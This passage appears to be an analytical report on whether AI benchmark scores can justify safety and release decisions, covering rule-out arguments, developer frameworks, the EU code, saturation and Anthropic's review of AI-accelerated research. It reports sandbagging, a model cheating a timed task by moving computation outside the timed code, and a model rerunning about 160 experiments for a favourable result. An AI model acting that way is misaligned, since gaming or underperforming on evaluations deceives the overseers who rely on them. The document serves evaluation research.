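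The ambiguous fraction is the share of candidates in mixed fibers, which are fibers with more than one right action. For cyber safeguards and the three models above, it is 100 percent if the developer reports only the mean and 67 percent if the developer reports only the maximum. Reporting both leaves it at 67 percent because B and C have the same mean and the same maximum. Adding the cyber score reduces it to zero. The completion curve shows what share of candidates an evaluator can settle at each budget for extra evidence, and the completion cost is the smallest budget that reaches a chosen share. Here the completion cost is almost zero because the developer already has the cyber score and only has to report it.

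Many decisions don't require a score that identifies the ideal action for every model. Under a more tolerant condition from Mansouri and Arai, a score is enough if one action is at most slightly worse than ideal for every model with that score. Suppose unnecessary cyber safeguards cause a loss of 1 unit and missing ones cause a loss of 100. Adding safeguards to every model with a mean of 60 is then never more than 1 unit worse than ideal. OpenAI made this kind of decision when it added safeguards to GPT-5.4 Thinking as a precaution.

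### What the experiments found

To isolate the problem, Mansouri and Arai first invented candidates whose properties they knew completely. The benchmark covered three dimensions, and the decision depended on a quantity that lay partly outside them. They used conformal prediction, a standard way of computing error ranges, with a target of 95 percent coverage. The ranges contained the true value 94.98 percent of the time for what the benchmark measured, but only 10.07 percent of the time for the quantity that mattered. The error in that quantity can be as large as

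δ + R × g

where δ is the benchmark's own error, g is the size of the part that the benchmark doesn't measure, and R is how much candidates can vary in that part. A perfect benchmark makes δ zero but leaves R × g unchanged. With δ at zero, the share of settled candidates was 100 percent when g was 0, 69.9 percent when g was 0.5 and 45.4 percent when g was 1. Mansouri and Arai built the gap into these data, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but gives no indication of how common it is.

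The next examples used real data from chemistry and materials science. One came from Tox21, a collection of laboratory tests on chemicals. The evidence was a compound's results on seven of the tests, and the decision depended on its result on another, called SR-p53. The ambiguous share was 97.9 percent, but a rule that gave each fiber (a group of compounds with the same evidence) its most common answer was wrong for only 1.19 percent of compounds. One exception is enough to make a fiber of several hundred compounds mixed. The ambiguous share is therefore a very strict measure, most appropriate when a single missed case would be extremely serious.

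For the materials database JARVIS, the task was to decide from a predicted formation energy whether a material's band gap, an electronic property, exceeded a set level. The most-common-answer rule was wrong in 20.3 percent of cases. Mansouri and Arai compared it with a policy that decides only when all known cases with similar evidence agree, and otherwise measures the missing property. This policy reduced false decisions to 0.128 percent in JARVIS and 0.027 percent in Tox21. The improvement is unsurprising, because the policy decided only 2.46 percent of the JARVIS materials and 0.66 percent of the Tox21 compounds from the benchmark evidence and measured the rest.

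In JARVIS, measuring was worthwhile as long as one measurement cost less than 20.7 percent of the cost of a false decision. In Tox21, the limit was 1.18 percent. If another toxicity test costs more than that, it is cheaper to act on the seven results and accept an occasional error. An insufficient score can therefore still be the best basis for a decision when errors are rare and do little harm, but it isn't safe to assume either condition for a biological weapon.

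The experiments also suggest adding measurements that target the gap. In the invented data, three such measurements raised the settled share from 45.8 to 70.8 percent. Three random ones raised it to 59.3 percent, and three that resembled the existing benchmark raised it to 54.0 percent. By analogy, an eleventh coding benchmark would probably add little to an assessment of biological risk.

A test on 187 JARVIS materials gave a similar result. One well-chosen measurement settled 72.0 percent of cases, while one that resembled the benchmark settled 15.1 percent. The better measurement was easy to choose, though, because it was a second estimate of the band gap and had a correlation of 0.98 with the answer. In Tox21, two well-chosen extra tests settled only 6.58 percent of compounds. A classifier given descriptions of the compounds' chemical structure decided 92.0 percent of cases and made false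 decisions in 0.95 percent.

If a benchmark score has a reliable link to a hidden quantity, a developer can sometimes make a decision without measuring that quantity. In another invented data set, knowing such a link raised the share of cases settled from 16.1 to 97.0 percent without any false decisions. A reliable link between general capability and cyber skill would help a developer in the same way, if it held for every new model.

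None of these experiments involved frontier AI models or their hazards. A similar audit of such models would require knowing the right action for many of them, which nobody does. The standard of proof would also have to be higher. The Tox21 policy relied on a fiber once 50 known compounds agreed, but 50 agreeing cases only rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a disagreement rate above 5.8 percent, which is far too loose a bound for rare failures at large scale.

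The reporting proposal doesn't depend on such an audit. Mansouri and Arai want benchmark reports to pair each score with the action it is meant to support, along with the evidence used, the ambiguous fraction, the completion curve and the resources needed to settle the remaining cases. For example, OpenAI would report its 73 percent on the cyber range with a statement that the score supports adding the safeguards for High capability but not a conclusion about attacks on hardened networks. Outsiders could then dispute whether the score justifies the action, which is hard when a developer publishes only the percentage.

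### Random error, bias and missing information

An insufficient score is easy to confuse with an inaccurate one. A score can contain random error, be biased or leave out information, and each fault needs a different remedy.

Random error makes scores vary when testers repeat a test, though larger samples reduce it. If a model can solve 60 percent of puzzles of a certain kind, its score has a standard error of about 5 points on a sample of 100 puzzles and about 2.5 points on a sample of 400. Researchers often don't report the size of this error. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark papers, only 16 percent of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

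Bias shifts scores systematically, and repeating the same test doesn't remove it. Jo and Wilson write an observed score as the true score plus random error plus shifts that depend on the question's wording, the model's settings and the context. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, distinguishes irrelevant difficulty, which makes scores too low, from irrelevant easiness, which makes them too high. A cyber test is irrelevantly difficult if it counts refusals as failures, and irrelevantly easy if its solutions were in the model's training data. A test can also mainly measure something other than what it was designed to measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) describes an earlier analysis in which scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, were more closely tied to reasoning than to bias.

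The mean of 60 for model B is exact and unbiased, but it lacks the information that the decision needs. Averaging removed that information, but in other cases nobody collected it, a fault that Messick calls construct underrepresentation. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports an analysis that sorted 194,955 public benchmark questions by the model capabilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. Hallucination accounted for 61.6 percent of the relevant coverage, while evading human oversight, self-replication and autonomous AI development had none, and more questions of the same kinds would not fill those gaps.

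A biased score can still be enough to make a decision. If a test understates every model's cyber ability by exactly 10 points, the developer can lower the danger level from 80 to 70. If it understates some models' ability by 10 points and others' by 30, and nobody knows which, models with the same score may need different safeguards. Moving the danger level can't fix this, because the bias has removed the information needed to tell those models apart.

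*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes a hypothetical law firm that tests an AI assistant for drafting research memos. Lawyers review each memo, and the firm tolerates serious defects in up to 3 percent of the final versions. For requests about termination clauses, 1 of 200 memos has a serious defect after review. The upper confidence bound is 2.35 percent, so the firm can accept this use. When testers add irrelevant cases to the assistant's search results, 2 of 200 memos have a serious defect and the bound rises to 3.11 percent. Because of random error, the firm cannot tell whether the true rate is within its limit, but a larger sample could settle this. No number of memos from the current version can establish how a later version will perform.

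For requests about reasonable notice, 18 final memos in 200 have defects, so the firm rejects this use. Reynolds keeps the two kinds of request apart because an average would hide this failure. If nine requests in ten concerned termination clauses, the overall defect rate would be 1.35 percent. The firm also rejects any use in which even one citation that leads to no real source survives the lawyers' review, however good the other results are.

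Averages hide changes in individual scores on real benchmarks too. Reynolds cites 32 comparisons in which researchers added irrelevant context to benchmark questions. Scores on individual questions typically moved by nearly seven percentage points, but the average typically changed by less than one because gains and losses cancelled out. A developer who looked only at the average would think the added context hardly mattered.

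### Why the decision determines which summary is enough

This standard may seem to rule out almost every number in use. Even B's cyber score of 90 summarizes many puzzles, and no release committee can read every transcript. Fisher described reducing data as the purpose of statistics, because the mind can't take in a large body of data. Reduction also often works well. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) finds that benchmark scores across many models have a roughly two-dimensional structure, so a few results can predict many others.

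But Fisher wanted a summary to retain the relevant information, and he noted that what is relevant depends on the question. Someone who studies only the correlation between two quantities can ignore their averages, which another inquiry might need. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) treated one source of evidence as more informative than another if it allows results at least as good in every possible decision problem. By this definition, the three hazard scores are more informative than their mean or their maximum, since anyone who has the scores can calculate both. Neither the mean nor the maximum is more informative than the other, because the maximum is better for deciding whether any area is dangerous, while the mean is better for a decision that depends on the total, such as how many staff hours to set aside for three reviews that each take longer as the score rises.

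A capability index can therefore be good enough for choosing which of fifty models to test first, where a mistake only delays a test. Using the same index to exempt some models from testing requires evidence that none of them is a specialist like B. People making the same kind of choice may also need different information because they weigh errors differently. *Partial Evidence Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that have access to only part of the relevant evidence, gives an example. A security team may prefer an agent that stops when evidence is missing, whereas a team checking a company before a purchase may prefer a partial answer with the gaps marked, so a single ranking of agents can't serve both.

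Jo and Wilson accept that developers can use simple averages as rough tools while improving a model, when speed and convenience may be worth some ambiguity. They are more concerned when people cite the same scores in safety claims without revisiting the assumptions behind them. An average that was good enough for choosing between two training runs can then become evidence for a release decision, even though nobody has checked whether it is good enough for that.

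## The argument that a low score rules out danger

Developers who cite a score in a release decision often use the rule-out argument, that a model with so low a score can't cause the harm in question. Meta's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, covers the harm of a fully automated attack that takes over a well-defended corporate network. Meta's example of an ability that would enable this attack is solving complex capture-the-flag puzzles as reliably as a professional. A model that solves only a quarter of such puzzles appears to lack this ability, and so appears unable to carry out the attack.

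Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. The harm requires a certain ability.
2. The test measures that ability, or something a model must be able to do first.
3. The testers' elicitation (the prompts, tools, computing time and training they used to draw out the model's best performance) came close to what real users could achieve.
4. The model did not hold back.
5. The score is below the threshold by a large enough margin.
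6. Nothing important will change before the next test.

If each premise had an independent 95 percent chance of being true, the chance that all six hold would be 74 percent. A false premise removes this reason for thinking the model safe, though it doesn't make the model dangerous. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* made the argument a basis for release, allowing Anthropic to deploy a model with its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds.

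### Objections and replies

Attackers may not need the ability that a benchmark tests. Someone who can't exploit a flaw in fully patched software may trick an employee into giving up a password, and a model that writes persuasive emails would help with that even if it scores badly on capture-the-flag tests. A developer can respond by mapping the routes to the harm and testing a step that all of them share. xAI's framework, for example, sets out five steps in designing a biological or chemical weapon with AI. But developers can map only the routes they think of. In the SaferAI review of twelve developers' frameworks, every developer scored 10 percent or less on processes for finding new kinds of risk.

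A test can also be harder than causing the harm, or different from it. A model might fail a puzzle that requires an obscure trick and still break into a company that hasn't updated its software for years. The best way to address this is to test prerequisites that are clearly easier than the harm. A model that can't find a flaw in a short program, even when told where to look, is unlikely to find an unknown flaw in a web browser. This works well until models pass the easier tests, which they do before they pass harder ones, and a pass doesn't rule out the harm.

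Elicitation is a harder problem because testers have only weeks with a model that people will use for years. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. After release, many more people try new prompts and tools, and some will get results that the testers did not. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, treats any one-time elicitation of a frontier model as a lower bound. Such a result can show that a model needs safeguards, but not that it is safe without them.

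Testers can reply that they only have to match the attackers in a particular scenario, and that they have advantages over them. They can test a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and they have engineers who can fix software faults that lower the score. The EU chapter requires them to match both the relevant attackers' skill at elicitation and the tools the model will have in normal use. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' reports with this requirement. It records measures such as flexible limits on the length of a model's work in cyber tests and repeated attempts in tests about weapons of mass destruction. Reported practice seems uneven. SaferAI gave OpenAI 90 percent for justifying its elicitation methods, Anthropic and Microsoft 75 percent, and five other developers zero.

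A model that recognises a test could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The assumption that a model did not sandbag is weakest for the most capable models, since they are the most likely to fool their testers. Testers can check for sandbagging by training the model on similar tasks, because a model hiding an ability would have to keep failing while the training rewarded success. This makes sandbagging harder but doesn't rule it out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes.

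The margin is hard to set because a gap in percentage points doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in capability. Suppose the threshold is 50 percent on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 in Epoch AI's formula. A model that scores 12 percent looks far from dangerous but is only 20 index points below the threshold, the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which came out about fourteen months apart. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company once used a sixfold buffer but replaced it in 2024 with informal estimates of future progress, because it had concluded that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. A developer can still insist on a wide margin where a mistake would be very harmful. Under the EU chapter, developers should also consider how accurate similar assessments have been, which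 would give the margin some empirical basis if they kept a record of their predictions.

Finally, a model can become more capable after testing if people give it better tools, more computing time or further training. Developers therefore retest. Anthropic used to repeat its full assessment after three months of such improvements, but extended this to six because the shorter interval left its teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods. Retesting helps only if the developer can still restrict the model, so it offers little protection once the weights are public. It can also miss changes outside the model, such as attackers' growing abilities or the falling cost of drawing out a model's capabilities. SaferAI gave ten of the twelve developers 10 percent or less for monitoring such changes.

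### Why a high score does not prove danger

If causing a harm requires an ability, an AI system that lacks the ability can't cause the harm, but one that has it may or may not be able to. Similarly, someone who can't swim can't swim the English Channel, but most people who can swim couldn't do it either.

Suppose that 10 percent of new models could cause a certain harm, and that 95 percent of those models and 30 percent of the rest pass a test. A model that fails has a 0.8 percent chance of being dangerous, and a model that passes has a 26 percent chance. The test is good at ruling out danger but poor at establishing it. Its ability to rule out danger depends heavily on elicitation, though. If poor elicitation or sandbagging causes 35 percent of the dangerous models to fail instead of 5 percent, the chance that a failing model is dangerous rises to 5.3 percent, nearly seven times as high.

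A high score can have a harmless explanation, such as test solutions in the training data. Even if the ability is real, an attacker still has to get past the model's safeguards and the target's defences.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), its first announcement about GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability after a few days of tests and expert assessments. It had not yet found that Astra met the definition, but it paused internal work with the model that fell short of stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all its agentic uses. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the definition only after further tests. Being unable to rule out the capability was enough reason to take precautions that OpenAI could later relax, because waiting for proof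 would have left the model under weaker controls.

### The case for capability thresholds

A developer could instead estimate the probability and severity of harm and set limits on them. This would address risk directly, but supporters of capability thresholds argue that such estimates are too uncertain to govern by. Suppose a developer multiplies the number of attacks, the chance that each succeeds and the average damage, and the 90 percent range for each factor runs from a tenth of the best guess to ten times it. If the errors are independent and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the 90 percent range for the product runs from about 1/54 of the best guess to 54 times it. A company that wanted to release a model could choose a convenient figure from that range and defend it.

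Testers can measure capabilities before anyone gets hurt, and outsiders with access to the model can repeat the tests. A threshold also lets a developer commit to safeguards before it knows which model will need them, when it has less to lose by being strict.

Thresholds still depend on an uncertain judgement about risk, because somebody has to decide how much ability is too much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that developers who don't state how much risk they accept still decide it implicitly through their choice of safeguards, where outsiders can hardly examine it. The case for thresholds is strongest when a developer makes each one measurable and publishes the reasoning behind it, because the developer then has to make the difficult judgement only once, in public, rather than before every release.

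The European Commission's chapter combines the two approaches. Developers must define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, and may add risk estimates to the definitions. They must also estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but the estimate can be a word such as "moderate". At least one tier must be above the model's current level, so every assessment that uses tiers includes a claim that the model has not reached some level of danger.

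### Scores in the developers' frameworks

Anthropic sets its thresholds mostly in words. One covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. In version 3.4 of its policy, still listed as the newest in December 2026, Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it weighs test results with other evidence in a Risk Report every three to six months, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate.

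Anthropic had already stopped relying on prespecified tests in 2024. It argued that they can miss new risks or set off alarms too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. Those are good reasons, but without a fixed test, outsiders have a harder time telling whether the company has applied the same standard to two models. Under the policy, the first safety arguments about sabotage by misaligned AI systems are expected to "rely heavily on capability limitations". As danger becomes harder to rule out, developers would add evidence about monitoring, restrictions and the model's propensities.

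According to AI Lab Watch, OpenAI runs cheap automated tests often and more rigorous "Deep Dives" less often. It then uses a Capabilities Report to assess whether the model has crossed a threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. As of July 2026, OpenAI's newest models were the three in the GPT-5.6 family. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but below High in AI self-improvement, the framework's third main category.

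The requirements that a threshold triggers can also change. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust them if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk landscape had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. SaferAI's December 2025 review found that most of the risk areas had a single level, rather than separate levels like OpenAI's High and Critical. The framework linked these levels to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but did not define the phrase. It described the levels for misaligned models as exploratory and gave no criteria for acceptable risk in that area. But it explained better than most why a given capability called for a given level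 of security. Google DeepMind updated the framework in April 2026, so some of these findings may be out of date.

SaferAI found few numbers in the twelve developers' written commitments. Eight scored 10 percent or less on quantitative risk indicators, the measurable thresholds that should trigger safeguards. Many used terms such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much a user's success would have to improve. None scored above 10 percent on measurable targets for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them. SaferAI graded commitments rather than practice, and its grades involve judgement. It also assessed an Anthropic policy that has since been replaced, though the new policy still has few numerical thresholds outside AI research.

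xAI provides an example of what numbers make possible. Its draft framework had specific capability thresholds, and its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyber evaluations. The final framework, published in August, no longer had them. This doesn't show why xAI removed the thresholds, but outsiders could notice the problem only because the draft had included them.

### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

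The EU chapter contains a formal version of the relative capability assessment, the comparison of a new model with an older one. It applies separately to each systemic risk, the AI Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models, such as large cyberattacks or loss of control over an AI system. The developer first needs a "safe reference model", which has to meet three conditions:

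- It was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for such models, has received its Model Report.
- The developer has sufficient knowledge of its architecture, capabilities, propensities, safeguards and affordances (the tools and access it has). The chapter assumes this for a developer's own models, and for others if the developer has all the information a full assessment would need, including the weights.
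- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its systemic risks are unacceptable.

A new model may then count as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three more:

- After identifying the risks, the developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- Its scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks, which must be at least state of the art, are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The benchmarks must measure both general capabilities and those specific to the risk. The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
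- No known difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

The developer must add a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. Low benchmark scores are therefore necessary but not sufficient. The rule applies to every score, not to their average, so a low score can't offset a high one.

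A model that qualifies releases its developer from several duties:

| Duty | Extent of the release |
| --- | --- |
| Have independent outside experts evaluate the model | For the risk in question |
| Give independent evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | For the risk in question |
| Send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months | If the model qualifies for every identified risk |
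| Publish a summary of the Model Report, where risk assessment or mitigation requires it | For a qualifying model |
| Publish a summary of the safety framework, where risk assessment or mitigation requires it | If all the developer's models qualify |

The developer still has to assess the risks, submit a Model Report that justifies the comparison, update it if the safety justification weakens, and report serious incidents. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete everything it had skipped. (A separate rule exempts a model from the chapter's security requirements if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download.)

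The provision saves effort on models that probably add little risk, but it has weaknesses. A model from before July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the chapter's full assessment. Small increases can also accumulate. A qualifying model can become the next reference once the AI Office has its report, and if each of ten successive models scores one point above its reference, the last is ten points above the original. The conditions don't require a comparison with the original model. Perhaps most seriously, the provision removes the outside evaluators, who would be well placed to notice if the developer's comparison was wrong.

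### When a test becomes too easy

Saturation undermines comparisons with both an older model and a threshold. If two models score 100 percent, the newer one's score is "equal", however much more capable it is. The requirement for state-of-the-art benchmarks should exclude a saturated test, but the developer then needs a harder one.

Even before scores reach 100 percent, they barely distinguish strong models. On a benchmark of 40 tasks with a slope of 0.1, a model 30 index points above the benchmark's difficulty should solve about 38 tasks, and a model 60 points above it should solve nearly all 40. The 30-point gap between these models is one and a half times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, yet luck could account for the difference in their scores. A threshold on this test is also no longer useful, because if 95 percent of both harmless and dangerous models pass, a pass doesn't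 change the estimated chance of danger.

By 2026, much of public cyber testing was saturated. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes David Slater, a co-founder of Armadin, which uses AI to attack its clients' systems to find weaknesses. Slater said that Armadin's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 his team considered those tests "useless". He has a commercial interest in making such agents seem powerful, but the saturation of Cybench and ExploitBench supports his account. Some tests of AI research are also saturated, and a study cited in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks.

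Evaluators can build harder tests, but models may improve before the new tasks are written and checked. In the October 2026 paper, researchers from LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and other institutions therefore asked whether they could use transcripts, the records of a model's reasoning, messages and tool use, to predict how models would do on harder tasks. Transcripts contain information that scores leave out, such as whether a model solved a puzzle directly or after many wrong turns.

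The researchers recreated saturation using past models. For each half-year, they took seven or eight models from the previous half-year as references and called a task saturated if the three strongest references all solved it. They then tested how well different methods, given only correct solutions to saturated tasks, could predict the ability of eight newer models on the remaining, harder tasks, which they measured with item response theory. The most successful method was pairwise judging, in which a language model compares two transcripts for evidence of ability.

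Across 16 models and four subjects, pairwise judging had a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the references. Squaring exaggerates the improvement, since the typical error fell from about 1.2 to 0.5 units. The baseline was also easy to beat because new models are usually better than the previous half-year's average. Still, the method did well in cybersecurity, where it reduced the squared error from 1.39 to 0.26 on tasks from two benchmarks, Cybench and InterCode.

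Hiding either the models' reasoning or their tool use roughly quadrupled the method's error in cybersecurity. This is a practical obstacle because outsiders often can't see the reasoning of the leading commercial models. But in coding, the method beat the baseline for all six commercial models tested, even without their reasoning.

The method failed with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When the researchers applied it to models from early 2025, using late-2024 models as references, it underestimated the mathematical ability of all five reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The mean squared error of its estimates was 6.20 for these models, compared with 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same period. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts only about halved the error. For a rule-out argument, underestimating a model is more dangerous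 than overestimating it, and the method did so just as a new kind of training had sharply raised ability.

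## How Anthropic judges whether AI is speeding up AI research

In 2026 Anthropic had to judge how much its models were speeding up AI research, but its tests for this had become too easy. The danger is a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the development of more capable AI systems. Anthropic counts AI among the fields where very fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. It used to rely on a set of automated research tasks to argue that this risk could be ruled out, but by February 2026 its models had saturated most of its tests of autonomous work.

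### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's Risk Report of that month argued that Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model it covered, posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. The tests were saturated, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In a review published in May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate to establish it.

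The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which meant a chance under 50 percent. The result would have looked the same whether all 16 employees had put the chance at 40 percent or at 1 percent. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* recommends adding an option for a chance below 1 percent.

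Five employees first gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Because Anthropic followed up only with these five, the follow-up was much more likely to lower the estimate than to raise it.

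METR also thought the question was too narrow. A survey about replacing researchers could miss an enormous speed-up in which AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, but people still chose the direction and no researcher was fully replaceable.

METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence from outside the report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and in the months since the model's release nobody had credibly reported that it was automating an important field of research. The second kind of evidence is no help to a developer who has to decide before release. METR therefore suggested that Anthropic also track things that would change earlier, such as how efficiently its algorithms use computing power. (Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication, an arrangement that METR wants to end. It asked for no redactions.)

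### Measuring the pace of progress

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, appeared on 7 April and still lists results on the old research tasks, but only for comparison with earlier models. One task is to make a piece of low-level code run faster. Anthropic equates a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of human work, and Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speedup. Opus 4.6 had achieved a 190-fold speedup with the standard software around it and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental version, so the software mattered about as much as the model. Anthropic excluded runs of another task in which Mythos Preview cheated by moving the computation out of the part of the program that the testers timed.

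On a harder task set by an outside tester, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning project, while Opus 4.6 had found two. The tester estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to come up with, implement and test those ideas. But the task gave fast, clear feedback, unlike most AI research.

Anthropic therefore added a measure of how fast its models were improving. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index's statistical method to build its own version, the AECI. The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so the model's AECI score was especially uncertain.

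To detect acceleration, Anthropic keeps only the models that set a new record on the index and plots their values against time. It picks one model as the breakpoint, fits a straight line to the models before it and another to those after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A slope ratio of 2 means that the index rose twice as fast after the breakpoint as before it.

Suppose a developer releases a model every six months, and the five models score 100, 106, 112, 118 and 136. The first four gain a steady point a month, and the last one jumps. If each line includes the breakpoint model, the least-squares slopes are as follows:

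| Breakpoint | Early slope (points a month) | Late slope (points a month) | Slope ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second model | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Third model | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Fourth model | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

All three ratios are calculated from the same five scores. A later breakpoint gives a higher ratio because fewer ordinary models are averaged in with the jump. The ratios depend just as much on the last score. If a different choice of benchmarks had put the final model at 130 instead of 136, they would be 1.3, 1.5 and 2.0.

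For the real data, Anthropic tried three breakpoints and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. It also refitted the index without some groups of benchmarks and models. It repeated the fit for each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend at release. Anthropic concluded that the trend had bent upward, but the size of the bend varied considerably with the data and method. The choice of benchmarks was its greatest uncertainty.

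The arbitrary scale of a capability index doesn't affect the ratio. But the ratio is reliable only if a point means as much at the top of the scale as lower down, and few benchmarks were available at the top to check this.

Anthropic uses the index to rule out a large speedup from AI, reasoning that AI can't be causing one if overall progress hasn't accelerated. This is a sensible first check, but it could fail if progress would otherwise be slowing down, for example because the easy ideas have run out. In that case, a steady pace may already depend on help from AI.

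### What caused the bend

In April, Anthropic's policy said a model reached the AI research threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerated AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. The acceleration had to come from AI because otherwise, Anthropic argued, hiring more staff or buying more computers could trigger a threshold intended to detect a feedback loop. A slope ratio near or above 2 was therefore a reason to investigate.

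Anthropic decided, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that Mythos Preview had not reached the threshold. It relied most on its experience of using the model every day. Its Responsible Scaling Officer judged, from talking to employees and watching their work, that the model was not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. In one of the failures the card describes, the model finished an optimisation job and then ran about 160 more experiments, many on identical code, to get a favourable measurement by chance. Anthropic acknowledges that outsiders will find it hard to examine a judgement like this, because the model does so well on any task defined clearly enough to serve as a test.

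Anthropic also surveyed 18 employees. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50 percent chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it questioned the respondents about their answers, as had happened in February, but this time it did not question them. That removed one of METR's objections, though the sample was still small.

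Anthropic then gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not caused a doubling. One was that the people behind the advances it could identify confirmed in interviews that they had worked without significant help from the weaker models available at the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but it is also the hardest to substantiate publicly, because the details would reveal its research. External reviewers received more information, but other readers can't tell how much of the bend these advances explain. The interviews also don't cover gains whose origin Anthropic could not identify.

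Anthropic also argues that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the work that went into building it, so any help from AI came from earlier models. The effect of Mythos Preview itself would appear only in its successors. This is correct, but it also limits the rule-out argument, because even a perfectly straight trend would have been evidence only about the earlier models, not the new one Anthropic was trying to judge.

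Anthropic's third argument is that the pace of progress rises much less than researchers' productivity, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI (a geometric mean of widely varying answers). Anthropic estimates that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of less than two, and that doubling the pace would require roughly ten times the observed uplift, or about a 40-fold increase in productivity. If the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, these figures imply that a fourfold productivity gain speeds up progress by only about 30 percent.

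Other assumptions leave a much smaller margin. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power. If AI speeds up only the algorithmic part, that part must go two to three times as fast to double overall progress. If labour and experiments also matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. The fourfold uplift is at the bottom of this range. Cotra stresses the uncertainty, but the disagreement with Anthropic is large, and the system card doesn't give the elasticity behind Anthropic's estimate.

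The fourfold figure may be too high. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt takes it to mean that AI helps as much as if the whole technical staff did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast, which he considers very unlikely. METR was also sceptical of people's estimates of how much AI helps them, because of its experiments on programmers' productivity. Counting output isn't much more reliable. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its engineers each contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. If staff overestimated how much AI helped them, Anthropic's conclusion is more plausible, though the survey is worse evidence for it.

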